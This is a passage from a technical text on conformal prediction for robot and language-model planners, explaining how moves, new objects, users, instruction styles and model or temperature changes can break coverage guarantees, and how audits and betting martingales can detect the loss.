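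ENCP's average step coverage met the target in all 54 comparisons across buildings. For the policy DUET on R2R, it was 96.5% at a target of 90%. Average step coverage is a much weaker criterion than covering every step of a route, because a route with one missed step still counts as mostly covered. If every route had six steps and each failed route missed exactly one, step coverage of 96.5% would mean that 21% of routes failed. For a household robot, one missed step can make the whole errand fail. The prediction sets were also large, averaging 6.7 actions in the DUET example.

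These results show that a change of buildings can void a guarantee that holds almost perfectly within a pool of routes. They don't show how much coverage would be lost in an ordinary move, because all the policies had trained in the calibration buildings, which gave them an advantage they lacked in the test buildings. A planner has a similar advantage when its calibration tasks are also in its knowledge base. A fairer comparison would calibrate and test in different buildings, all new to the policy. A household planner that uses a general-purpose language model has usually not trained in either the old home or the new one, so it may lose less coverage. One that has been fine-tuned on tasks from the calibration homes could have the same problem as ENCP's policies.

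Asking for help can restore much of the lost reliability, but the robot may need help often. In unfamiliar R2R buildings, DUET reached its goal on 71.2% of routes without help. When a simulated assistant supplied the correct action for every prediction set with more than eight actions, success rose to 91.1%, with help requested at 32.3% of decisions. Asking whenever the set contained more than one action raised success to 98.8% and the help rate to 68.7%. The assistant knew the whole building and never made a mistake. Feliren and colleagues tried these set-size limits on the test routes themselves, so the figures show the trade-off between success and requests for help, not how well a limit chosen beforehand would perform.

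### From a simulator to two flats

CPNav, the object-searching robot calibrated in a simulator, succeeded in 83% of its trials in two real flats, well above the promised 55%. But an uncalibrated version that Chen and colleagues tested there also beat the promised rate, succeeding in 16 of 24 trials (67%). The trials are therefore weak evidence about whether the threshold from the simulator was right for the flats.

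The number of homes also limits how much the trials can show. If each flat hosted 12 trials and outcomes within a flat had a correlation of 0.1, the 24 trials would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. The 500 calibration episodes don't have this problem, because each used a randomly chosen building, but all the buildings came from the simulator's collection.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on simulated and real episodes being exchangeable. They describe the two flats as "in-distribution" because they are standard apartments, but report no measurement to support this. They also attribute the robot's higher success rate in the flats partly to the flats' smaller size. If that is right, the flats differed from the simulated buildings in a way that helped the robot. A large house could have the opposite effect.

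The robot's body can also cause a shift. In simulation, with the threshold unchanged, narrowing the camera's field of view from 131° to 101° reduced success from 86% to 73%. Lowering the camera from 90 to 45 centimetres reduced success to 67%. These figures measure success rather than coverage, but they show why Chen and colleagues matched the simulated camera to the real one before calibrating for the flats. An engineer who reuses a threshold on a shorter robot has changed the scenario distribution, even in the same home.

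### Calibrating on whole rooms

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of counting tasks by treating each environment as one calibration item. In the paper, a four-legged robot has to cross a room without hitting any chairs. An object detector draws a box around each chair it detects, and calibration determines how far to enlarge the boxes so that they enclose the real chairs.

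The calibration set consists of 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres square, with one to five chairs placed at random. Dixit and colleagues ran the detector from the same 2,000 positions in each room. A room's score is the smallest enlargement of the detector's boxes that makes them contain the chairs from every position, with allowances for chairs outside the robot's view. The 800,000 combinations of room and position therefore yield only 400 scores. At an error rate of 15%, and with the same adjustment for δ = 0.01 as in KnowNo, the boxes had to grow by about 75 centimetres on each side.

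Taking the worst position also accounts for changes in the robot's path. Larger boxes make the robot choose other paths, so it sees the chairs from positions that a calibration along its old paths would have missed. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with one that averages the detector's errors over positions. The averaging method enlarged the boxes by only 5 centimetres. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot collided in 14% of rooms when it used the averaged threshold and in none when it used the worst-case one.

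They then tested the robot with 30 arrangements of real chairs that were not in the detector's training or calibration data. It stayed safe in 27 of them, or 90%, compared with the guaranteed 85%. With the averaged threshold, it hit a chair in half of the arrangements. The real tests used four to eight chairs, while calibration used one to five, so the test conditions did not exactly match the calibration distribution. All 30 arrangements were also in rooms of the same size, so the result is little evidence of how safe the robot would be in a narrow hallway or a cluttered bedroom.

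The guarantee is an average over rooms, but within each room it is stronger than the hierarchical guarantee. In at least 85% of new rooms from the same distribution, the enlarged boxes work from every position checked, so the robot's errors do not depend on where it walks. A household planner could copy this design by scoring each home by its worst task, but one strange request would determine a home's score, and the robot would ask about almost everything. Duchi and colleagues' method is less strict because it lets each home miss a share ε of its tasks.

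Dixit and colleagues could furnish 400 rooms in a simulator, but calibrating a household planner on real requests from as many homes would require recruiting 400 families. Simulated homes are cheaper, but the guarantee then covers only homes from the simulator. For a 15% error rate, 20 to 40 real homes with 10 to 20 labelled tasks each would be a reasonable compromise, because the hierarchical threshold is then only 8 to 16 ranks above the one for 400 independent tasks.

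## New objects, instruction styles, users and model versions

A robot can also lose its guarantee without leaving home. People buy things and change how they phrase requests, a new flatmate moves in, or a company updates the language model behind the planner. As with a move, expected coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. Some of these changes don't reduce coverage at all, while others can eliminate most of it.

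### Which changes matter

A task's score depends on what the robot sees and hears, what the user wants, and how the planner assigns confidence. New objects, instruction styles, users or model versions can therefore change the inputs, the mix of task types, the correct answers or the planner's scores.

An engineer can check a new task by asking whether the calibration draw would have produced it, with the same correct answer, as often as it comes up now. The planner must also score the task the same way it scored the calibration tasks.

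| Change | What moves | Did the task have its proper chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a request that has always come up about once a year | Nothing | Yes, even if no calibration task resembles it |
| The household buys an air fryer | The inputs | No, because no calibration task could involve it |
| People stop saying which mug they want | The mix of task types | No, because such requests used to be rarer |
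| A new flatmate wants the soda in the middle drawer | The correct answers | No, because the same words had a different answer |
| A provider changes how it runs the model | The planner's scores | Yes, but the threshold came from different scores |

A type of task can be missing from the calibration set even if it had the right chance of being sampled. If one request in a thousand concerns the smoke alarm, about two thirds of all calibration sets of 400 tasks contain no such request. The guarantee allows for this because it averages over all requests, including rare ones. Nor do a few examples of a task show that the set represents it adequately. If requests about the stove made up 2% of the 400 calibration tasks but now make up 10% of all requests, they are under-represented even though the set contains about eight of them.

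A single event can move several things at once. The new flatmate may bring unfamiliar mugs, speak less clearly and want different things.

### Clearer or vaguer instructions

Suppose that a threshold covers the correct step for 95% of clear instructions and 45% of vague ones. If v is the share of vague instructions, then

coverage = 0.95 × (1 − v) + 0.45 × v = 0.95 − 0.5v

When 80% of the calibration instructions are clear and 20% are vague, coverage is 85%. If users later give clear and vague instructions equally often, coverage drops to 70%.

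| Vague instructions | Coverage | Failures on clear instructions, per 100 tasks | Failures on vague instructions, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 85% | 4 | 11 |
| 50% | 70% | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| 80% | 55% | 1 | 44 |

Coverage falls by five percentage points for every ten-point rise in the share of vague instructions. This holds if the vague instructions are no vaguer than before. If people also leave out more detail, coverage of vague instructions will probably drop below 45%, and overall coverage will fall further.

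Statisticians call a change in the mix a subpopulation shift. In tests on artificial data, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found cases where ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target after such a shift.

KnowNo's simulated tabletop shows how much the type of instruction matters to a real planner. Ren and colleagues calibrated separately for each type of ambiguity, always with a target of 85%:

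| Type of ambiguity | Example | Scenarios in which the robot asked | Average number of options in the prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "receptacle" for a bowl | 18% | 1.18 |
| Spatial | "next to" for one particular side | 69% | 2.23 |
| Numeric | "a few blocks" | 79% | 2.17 |

Because each type had its own threshold, the harder types led to more questions rather than more failures. A single threshold for all three would probably have produced too many questions about attributes and too many failures on the other two types. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) describes the same unevenness across query types in image search and uses a separate threshold for each.

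Separate thresholds protect coverage when the mix of request types changes, but the robot may still ask questions more or less often. At KnowNo's rates, if a user's requests were 80% attribute, 10% spatial and 10% numeric, the robot would ask about 29% of them. If the three types became equally common, that would rise to 55%.

How much help a robot will need is also hard to predict from an instruction's wording alone. Ren and colleagues describe the spatial instructions as the most ambiguous of the three types, yet the robot asked for help more often with the numeric ones.

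The rules tested without a calibrated threshold deviated further from the target as the instructions became more ambiguous. One rule, which had the language model list possible options, completed only 35% of tasks with spatial instructions.

Ivanova and colleagues come closer to testing one threshold on several types of request. They calibrated KnowNo and two similar methods on 100 kitchen tasks, half of them ambiguous, and tested them on 800 others. The methods generally did worse on the ambiguous tasks. With most models, a method asked for help on nearly every task or almost none, whatever the type of ambiguity. Ivanova and colleagues checked whether the prediction set contained keywords from the intended action, so their results don't measure coverage in the conformal sense. The results still fit the pattern in the mixture example.

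### The same request in different words

Rewording an instruction can affect how a robot responds even if the request is just as clear. This matters most when a program or language model wrote the calibration instructions but people give the real ones. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), a paper on models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, describes the language in robot training data as much narrower and more repetitive than the language people use.

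*Robots Ask the Way* (2026) tested a robot that asks people for directions while looking for someone, and compared human-written directions with ones generated by a language model. Twenty participants wrote directions for situations the model had also described, and theirs were simpler and less detailed. In a test of 100 episodes, the robot found its target 72% of the time with human directions and 78% with generated ones. The human result had a standard deviation of five points, so the six-point gap is only weak evidence that human directions reduce the robot's success rate.

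In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a language model reworded the instructions for a simulated household robot but kept the goals the same. The robot's success rate fell from 39.2% to 35.0%. After the robot was trained on more varied descriptions of each task, rewording changed its success rate by less than one percentage point. These results suggest that varied language during training makes a robot less sensitive to phrasing. However, both come from a single run, and they measure how well the robot carried out instructions and do not directly measure a planner's confidence scores.

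Varied language in the calibration set lets the threshold reflect how well the planner handles different wordings, but it doesn't make the planner better at understanding people. For the threshold to be right, each way of speaking has to appear in the set about as often as it does in the home where the robot works.

### New objects

A new object might not change the scores. If the household switches to another brand of cola that appears often in the language model's training data, the planner will probably assign the correct step about the same confidence as before.

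Adding a second mug can matter more. Suppose 10% of all requests are for "the mug", and the second mug turns them from clear to vague. In the mixture example, this lowers coverage from 85% to 80%, even though users phrase their requests as before. An engineer who reads only the instructions in the log would miss the change.

Some objects need special handling. A glass bowl with a thin metal rim should not go in the microwave, but a planner may confidently put it there if its description of the room says only "glass bowl". If the household had no such bowl during calibration, the threshold doesn't reflect this mistake.

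Wang and colleagues tested their planner, CoFineLLM, on unfamiliar objects. They kept the threshold from the grid world with keys, balls, boxes and doors, and ran the planner on 80 scenarios with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The target was 95%. They also tested a baseline, the same language model fine-tuned without a penalty for large prediction sets.

| | Familiar objects | New objects |
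|---|---|---|
| CoFineLLM: coverage | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| CoFineLLM: steps that needed help | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| CoFineLLM: missions planned without help | 49.8% | 71.7% |
| Baseline: coverage | 98.7% | 95.1% |
| Baseline: steps that needed help | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Baseline: missions planned without help | 41.2% | 58.9% |

Both planners stayed above the target, which Wang and colleagues call interesting given the shift. One likely reason is that both had covered 98.7% of scenarios before the change, so they could lose more than three percentage points and still meet the target.

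The correct action also depended little on what the objects were. The planner chose from the same six actions in both worlds: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Its prompt described positions in phrases such as "a yellow ball 1 step left", and the actions needed to reach an object in that position are the same for a ball and a fire hydrant.

Finally, the new world was smaller, with a grid of 3 × 5 cells instead of the 6 × 6 used in calibration. Shorter routes give the planner fewer chances to be unsure of a correct step, which fits the large rise in missions planned without help.

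In general, coverage falls only if more of the correct steps score above the threshold. A shift that makes tasks easier lowers the scores and raises coverage. If scores change but stay on the same side of the threshold, coverage doesn't change.

The result gives no guarantee for new objects, however. Cones and hydrants had no chance of appearing in calibration, so the conformal proof doesn't apply to them, and the 98.1% is only a measurement in one new world. That world also had a smaller grid, which may have offset a loss of reliability caused by the new objects. A larger world with the same objects could give a worse result.

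The shift did harm the baseline model, whose failure rate rose from 1.3% to 4.9%. It still met the target only because its performance had started so far above it. With 80 scenarios, even these figures are imprecise.

Unfamiliar subject matter can reduce coverage. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on exam questions from different subjects. With ordinary thresholds, coverage fell where the shift between calibration and test questions was strongest.

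### A different person

A new user may want a different result from the same words in the same room. In KnowNo's food-sorting task, for example, the instruction was "Can you sort things I like and dislike in blue and green plates?", and the prompt left out some of the simulated user's preferences, including a dislike of cheese.

Suppose the planner gives a confidence of 0.90 to putting the cheese on the plate for disliked foods and 0.07 to putting it on the other plate. The correct step scores 0.10 for the original user, but 0.93 for someone with the same listed preferences who likes cheese. The planner receives the same input in both cases, so it makes the same choice. If the threshold is 0.62, it will put the second user's cheese on the wrong plate every time, without asking.

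One such disagreement can have a large effect because KnowNo scores a whole plan by its least confident correct step. In Ren and colleagues' scenario distribution, 3 tables in 28, or about 11%, include cheese, so a disagreement about cheese alone could lower coverage by up to 11 percentage points. If the new user also liked pizza, which the original user disliked, the two disagreements would affect about 21% of tables.

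The engineer could add the new user's preferences to the prompt so that the planner could answer correctly. The different preferences would then be a change in the inputs. A calibration set that included many people's preference lists could cover this change, but Ren and colleagues' set could not because they simulated only one user.

*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a change of user can matter when a robot has to guess what someone wants. In its system, which has no language planner, a person steers a seven-joint robot arm with a two-dimensional joystick. A neural network predicts the person's intended movement and gives a range for each joint. Coverage is the share of moments at which the ranges contain the intended movement, and the target was 90%.

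They compared the network's own ranges with ranges that adaptive conformal prediction adjusted to the person over time:

| User | Network's own ranges | After adaptive calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: moves straight to the object, as in the training data | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| Unfamiliar: takes very indirect paths | 68.8% | 90.2% |
| New joystick habits (four users) | under 10% each | higher, but below the target |

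Coverage fell by 13 points for the unfamiliar user, who took indirect paths, and almost to zero for the four users with new joystick habits. This difference makes sense because the first user still meant the same thing by each joystick movement, so mainly the inputs were new. For the other four, the same input had a different correct answer. One was a simulated user who differed from the training data only in using one joystick direction for up and down instead of forward and back. The other three were real people who had never steered a robot this way.

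The figures need some caution because a researcher played both the familiar and the unfamiliar user, and the test of joystick habits used a single path of the arm. On that path, the network's own ranges covered only 68% of movements even for familiar habits. Those ranges had no conformal guarantee, so the experiment doesn't show how much coverage a properly calibrated threshold would lose with a new user.

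Adaptive calibration changes the error level α after every movement:

new α = old α + 0.005 × (0.10 − miss)

Here, "miss" is 1 if the range failed to contain the intended movement and 0 if it contained it. A miss lowers α by 0.0045, which widens the next ranges, and a success raises it by 0.0005. The method brings the long-run failure rate to 10% whatever the user does, but after T movements the average failure rate is only guaranteed to be within 181/T of 10%. For a path of about 35 movements, 181/T is greater than 1, so the limit guarantees nothing. Zhao and colleagues attribute the shortfall with new joystick habits to the short path.

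Reducing the limit to five percentage points takes 3,620 movements. A joystick can supply these quickly, but a household robot with 20 requests a day would need about six months to collect as many. It would also need the correct answer to every request, including those it handled without asking.

The original user's preferences can change too. Someone who starts a diet may want different snacks but ask for them in the same words. This affects the planner in the same way as a new user with different preferences. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a paper on robots that learn from a person's corrections, treats such changes in a user as a distribution shift.

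### A different language model

A new model can leave the tasks and the correct answers exactly as they were and still void the guarantee, because the old threshold came from another model's scores. In the kitchen experiment, Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo with three language models at a target of 85%:

| Language model | Correct plans | Scenarios with a question | Average number of options in the prediction set |
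|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | 87% | 67% | 2.22 |
| PaLM-2L, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 86% | 67% | 1.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 86% | 2.50 |

The guarantee that Ren and colleagues describe as robust to the choice of model holds only if each model's threshold is computed from its own scores. For instance, GPT-3.5's bias against the letters A and B affects about two in five correct steps and raises many of their scores. When GPT-3.5 scores the calibration tasks, the bias also raises the threshold, which keeps more options in the set. A threshold taken from PaLM-2L would not allow for this bias, so the set would omit the correct step more often.

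A more accurate model can also have lower coverage with an old threshold. Suppose an old model ranks the correct step first in 70% of tasks and usually gives it some confidence in the rest, so the prediction set contains the correct step in 85% of tasks. A new model ranks the correct step first in 80% of tasks but always puts nearly all its confidence on its first choice. With the old threshold, its prediction set contains only that choice, so coverage drops to 80%. The robot would also stop asking questions, which an owner could easily mistake for an improvement.

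The name of a model isn't enough to identify it. Ren and colleagues' GPT-3.5 was text-davinci-003, while Ivanova and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A calibration record that listed only "GPT-3.5" would leave out which one produced the scores.

*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) gives a limit on the coverage lost when someone reuses a threshold after a model update. It compares both versions with an ideal reference model. If errors in training account for a slack of ε₁ in the old version's coverage and ε₂ in the new one's, coverage stays at or above

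1 − ε − ε₁ − ε₂

where ε is the target error rate. With a target of 85% and a slack of five points for each version, the limit is 75%. But nobody can compute the reference model in practice, so an engineer usually can't tell how large the slacks are. A new threshold from the updated model's own scores restores the guarantee, and any training error then leads to larger prediction sets instead of lost coverage.

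### The same model with different settings

The way a provider runs the model can change its confidences even if its trained parameters stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested two settings that providers and users often change. The first is the number format of the model's parameters, which take up less memory when stored with fewer bits. The second is the temperature, which controls how strongly the model concentrates its probability on the most likely answers.

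They combined three number formats and four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) into 12 configurations. They tested eight small language models on four collections of tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, with a coverage target of 90%. In the main experiment, every model ran in the lowest-precision format at a temperature of 0.5, while the threshold came from each of the 12 configurations in turn. The prompts, the possible answers and the trained model stayed the same.

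| Collection | Same settings in calibration and use | Different settings: average coverage | Different settings: worst coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Each worst-case figure is an average over the eight models, each with its least favourable calibration settings, so some models did worse than 50.8% on MMLU-Pro. The calibration sets contained 2,500 to 8,000 tasks, far too many for an unlucky sample to explain the losses. On the fourth collection, of mobile phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, though six of the eight models still fell short of it under the worst calibration settings.

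For example, suppose that at a temperature of 1 a planner assigns probabilities of 0.60 to a wrong step, 0.30 to the correct one and 0.10 to a third, and that an option needs at least 0.25 to stay in the prediction set. Two options remain, so the robot asks for help. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Only the wrong step now remains, so the robot carries it out. The order of the options hasn't changed, so someone who checked only the model's first choice would see no difference between the two settings.

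Raising the temperature to 2 would give 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the robot would still ask. Higher temperatures tend to keep more options in the set, so a mismatch can also push coverage above the target and lead to needless questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple order of settings from safe to risky. For a fixed number format in use, average coverage on DBpedia-14 across the temperatures in use ranged from 57% for one model to 92% for another under mismatched settings.

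They conclude that changing either the temperature or the number format alone is enough to cause losses. Temperature clearly matters, but the evidence on number formats is weaker because the experiment meant to isolate them fixed only the temperature in use. By their description, the thresholds still came from all the other configurations, including those with other temperatures.

An engineer who can't control the settings could calibrate separately for each configuration and use the highest threshold. In the main experiment, this restored coverage for nearly every model and collection. This approach works only for configurations the engineer has tested, and in most of them the robot may ask more questions than it needs to.

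Text that software adds to the prompt can have a similar effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) showed language models other AI agents' answers alongside each question. When all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%, although the questions had not changed. A household planner could have the same problem if an update added suggestions from another robot or notes from earlier conversations to its prompts, and the calibration prompts had not included such text.

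Replacing the planner can also cause problems when the robot carries out the chosen step, because another model executes the planner's instructions. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, a simulated robot's success rate fell from 39.2% to 32.5% when the experimenters replaced the planner Fable 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A new threshold would restore coverage of the planner's steps, but KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry them out. Anyone who replaces the planner should therefore also test the control software with the new planner's instructions.

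## Checking whether a calibration still holds

The most direct way to check a threshold is to label a random sample of the tasks the robot now faces and count how often the prediction set lacked the correct step. With 60 tasks and a target coverage of 85%, it is reasonable to raise an alarm at 14 or more misses. If coverage is still 85%, this check gives a false alarm about 6% of the time. If coverage has dropped to 70%, it detects the drop 90% of the time. Signals that need no labels, such as the help rate, can react sooner, but they miss some of the most harmful changes.

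### Drawing the sample

An audit has to include tasks the robot did without asking, because confident mistakes are among them. For a household robot it could work like this:

1. Before the audit starts, the engineer fixes the number of tasks and the number of misses that will count as an alarm.
2. After each request, the software picks it for the audit with a fixed probability, such as one in ten, whether or not the robot would have asked about it.
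3. For each picked request, the robot saves its description of the room, the options and their confidences. It then asks the user what they want, before showing which step it would have taken.
4. Someone turns the answer into a label. The task is a miss if the prediction set lacked the correct step.

At 20 requests a day, collecting 60 tasks takes about a month. If the robot normally acts alone on 70% of requests, the audit adds one or two questions a day.

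The engineer should count dropped objects separately, since a new threshold won't fix a weak gripper. Missing answers can also affect the result, because people may skip questions when they are in a hurry and have spoken carelessly. If five of the 60 answers are missing, the engineer should calculate the result twice, first counting none of the five as misses and then counting all of them.

### Sixty tasks at a promised 85%

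If coverage is exactly 85% and the tasks are independent, the number of misses in 60 tasks follows a binomial distribution with an average of 9. The chance of k or more misses is the sum of

C(60, j) × 0.15ʲ × 0.85⁶⁰⁻ʲ

over all j from k to 60, where C(60, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks out of 60. In a spreadsheet, 1 − BINOM.DIST(13, 60, 0.15, TRUE) gives the chance of 14 or more.

| Alarm level | Alarm if coverage is 85% (false alarm) | Alarm if coverage is 80% | Alarm if coverage is 70% |
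|---|---|---|---|
| 12 misses | 18% | 55% | 97% |
| 14 misses | 6% | 31% | 90% |
| 16 misses | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |

A threshold adjusted for a particular calibration set gives fewer false alarms. With 400 calibration tasks, its coverage averages about 89%, and at that coverage the chance of 14 or more misses is 0.5%.

Sixty tasks are too few to detect a small drop in coverage. An engineer would need to audit about 340 tasks to detect a fall from 85% to 80% four times in five, with a 5% false alarm rate. An audit also averages coverage over the whole period it spans. If coverage falls from 85% to 70% halfway through the month, the alarm goes off only about half the time.

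### How much small published checks can show

The same arithmetic gives an interval for the true rate behind a published result. This interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from the lowest to the highest rate at which a result at least as extreme would have at least a 2.5% chance. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control software by repeated trials, notes that the interval requires independent trials from one distribution.

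| Check | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CPNav in two flats (Chen and colleagues) | 20 of 24 searches succeeded | 63% to 95% |
| The same robot without calibration | 16 of 24 succeeded | 45% to 84% |
| CoFineLLM with new objects (Wang and colleagues) | about 78 of 80 covered | 91% to 99.7% |
| Their baseline with new objects | about 76 of 80 covered | 88% to 99% |
| An audit with exactly the expected misses | 51 of 60 covered | 73% to 93% |

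CPNav's interval lies above the promised 55% coverage, but the interval is for the rate of successful searches. Chen and colleagues define coverage as keeping every step of one reference path to the target. If the threshold removes a step of that path, the robot can still reach the target by another, so its success rate can be higher than its coverage. The trials are even weaker evidence that calibration helps. If the calibrated and uncalibrated robots were equally good, a gap of four or more successes would occur by chance in about one comparison in four.

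The counts for CoFineLLM are approximate because Wang and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. Its 95% target is well inside the interval, so the planner's coverage could have fallen to 92% and still produced this result. A check with two misses needs 124 scenarios to show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%.

A perfect score can also mislead when there are few trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, which is too low to confirm a promised rate of 85%. Repeating trials with the same few objects doesn't solve this problem. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses the number of objects as the sample size, however many trials each one gets.

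### Checking after every task

An engineer can schedule an audit for changes that happen on a known date, such as a move or a model update, but other changes are gradual. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built a monitor for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. The monitor predicts the robot's next sensor readings and flags a run if the prediction's uncertainty exceeds a conformal threshold computed from normal runs. They warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings or operators' behaviour tend to shift the data, so the promised false-alarm rate does not strictly hold in use. For long deployments, they recommend adapting or refitting the threshold.

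Repeating the 60-task audit every month would eventually catch gradual changes, but each audit adds another chance of a false alarm. With an alarm at 14 misses and coverage steady at 85%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 51%. Looking at the count every day and stopping as soon as it seems bad also raises the false-alarm rate.

Conformal test martingales avoid this problem. A martingale is a sequence of values whose expected next value always equals the current one, like a gambler's capital in a fair game. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use such a game to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. Each new labelled task gets a score, which is ranked among all the scores so far:

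p = (number of higher scores + u) / (number of scores, including the new one)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are no ties. If the old and new tasks are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and earlier values don't help to predict it, so nobody can expect to make money by betting on it. If tasks have become harder for the planner, high scores become more common, so p tends to be small and someone who bets on small values makes money.

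A simple betting rule starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each task. This factor averages exactly 1 if the tasks are exchangeable. The table shows an invented run that starts from the ten calibration scores in the earlier worked example, with u set to 0.5 each time to keep the arithmetic simple.

| New score | Higher scores so far | p | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
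| 0.70 | 1 of 10 | 0.14 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 0.93 | 0 of 11 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.99 |
| 0.20 | 7 of 12 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| 0.88 | 1 of 13 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 2.56 |
| 0.66 | 4 of 14 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.07 |
| 0.95 | 0 of 15 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 4.51 |

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital in a fair game ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, and an alarm set at 100 at most 1%, however often the engineer looks. In the example, the capital is still well below both levels after six tasks.

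An engineer usually doesn't know in advance which way the scores will move. Vovk and colleagues split the starting capital equally between betting on small values, betting on large values and not betting, and redistribute 1% of the total after each observation. They tested this on models that predict wine quality. The models were calibrated on 1,000 white wines and then given red ones. With an alarm at 100, the median delay ranged from 55 to 720 labelled red wines, depending on the model and the score. At two audited tasks a day, this delay would last four weeks to a year. *Betting on Moments* (2026), which develops another betting rule, comes with a free Python package, online-cp.

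### Betting on misses

A rank test can raise an alarm over a change that leaves coverage above the target. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore such changes, and presents sequential tests that detect increases in a chosen kind of error.

For a robot planner with an 85% coverage target, a simple test of this kind doubles the capital after each miss and multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82, after each covered task. At a miss rate of 15%, the average factor is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 = 1, and at lower miss rates it is below 1. If coverage has already dropped to 70% when the test starts, the capital reaches 20 after about 45 audited tasks on average. This is faster than the 60-task audit, and the 5% limit on false alarms applies to the robot's whole working life.

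This bet is slow to detect a drop in coverage that comes late. After 60 tasks at 85% coverage, the capital would typically have shrunk to about 0.03. If coverage then fell to 70%, the capital would take about 50 tasks to return to its starting value of 1. Vovk and colleagues describe a remedy, CUSUM, which compares the capital with its lowest earlier value instead of its starting value. CUSUM loses the lifetime limit on false alarms, but with an alarm level of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 audited tasks, or about 16 months at two a day.

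### When new scores enter the comparison

The rank test also becomes less sensitive to a change as more tasks arrive after it, because each new score is ranked against other new scores as well as the original ones. In the invented run, the score of 0.66 had a p-value of 0.30 because three of the four higher scores were new. Against the original ten scores alone, its p-value would have been 0.14. Vovk and colleagues saw some of their martingales stop growing for this reason.

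Comparing each new score only with the original calibration scores prevents this, but the values of p are then no longer independent. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, work out the correct odds. With n calibration scores, the chance that the t-th new score gets rank j is

(1 + number of earlier new scores with rank j) / (n + t)

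Suppose there are ten calibration scores and the first three new scores are all higher than those ten. Even if nothing has changed, the chance that the fourth new score is also higher than all ten is 4/14, or 29%. This is because the calibration set may have contained too few difficult tasks, and each high score makes that more likely. A fair bet on the fourth score has to use 29% instead of 1/11, which was the chance for the first.

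Kuang and Xia also prove that small calibration sets limit what any such test can detect. Their bound implies that, with ten calibration scores and a 5% false alarm rate, a test that is valid for every distribution can detect a shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed scores at most 47% of the time, however long monitoring continues. With 400 scores, the limit rises to almost 100%. Betting on misses avoids this limit because it compares coverage with a fixed target.

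### Signals that need no labels

Labels are slow to collect, but a robot can record whether it asked for help and how large its prediction set was for every request. Suppose it asked for help on about 30% of requests when it was calibrated. In a week with 140 requests, it should ask about 42 times, and with only chance variation the number would usually fall between 31 and 53. Sixty questions in a week would be a good reason to start an audit early.

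Software can also compare new inputs with the calibration inputs. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, tested this on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They trained a neural network to judge whether two samples come from the same distribution. Each correct judgement multiplied the capital, a running measure of evidence that the inputs had changed, by about 1.46, and each wrong one multiplied it by 0.54. The alarm threshold was 100, so an alarm took at least 13 steps.

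One monitor ran on the camera images and another on the system's outputs. Noise added to the images set off an alarm after 15 steps on average, and a new airport did so after 22. Neither monitor gave a false alarm in tests without a shift. Using both monitors also helps identify a repair. If only the images have changed, the camera may need replacing, whereas a change in the outputs points to a new environment and a need for more training data.

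The model's uncertainty can also be a signal. Kuang and Xia monitored how evenly an image classifier spread its confidence over the possible answers. With only 20 clean images for comparison, their test detected severe image corruption within 28 new images in 80% of trials.

### Changes these signals miss

If a new user gives the same instructions but wants different things, the planner's inputs and confidences stay the same, so neither the help rate nor any test of the inputs can reveal the difference. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simulated data, which it compares to predicting a dangerous infection from a patient's age. When the link between age and risk changed but the ages did not, a monitor of the inputs raised no alarm, but one that used the true outcomes did.

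If a planner becomes confidently wrong, as can happen when a provider lowers the model's temperature, it asks fewer questions. In Wang and colleagues' test with new objects, the baseline also asked fewer questions while failing more often.

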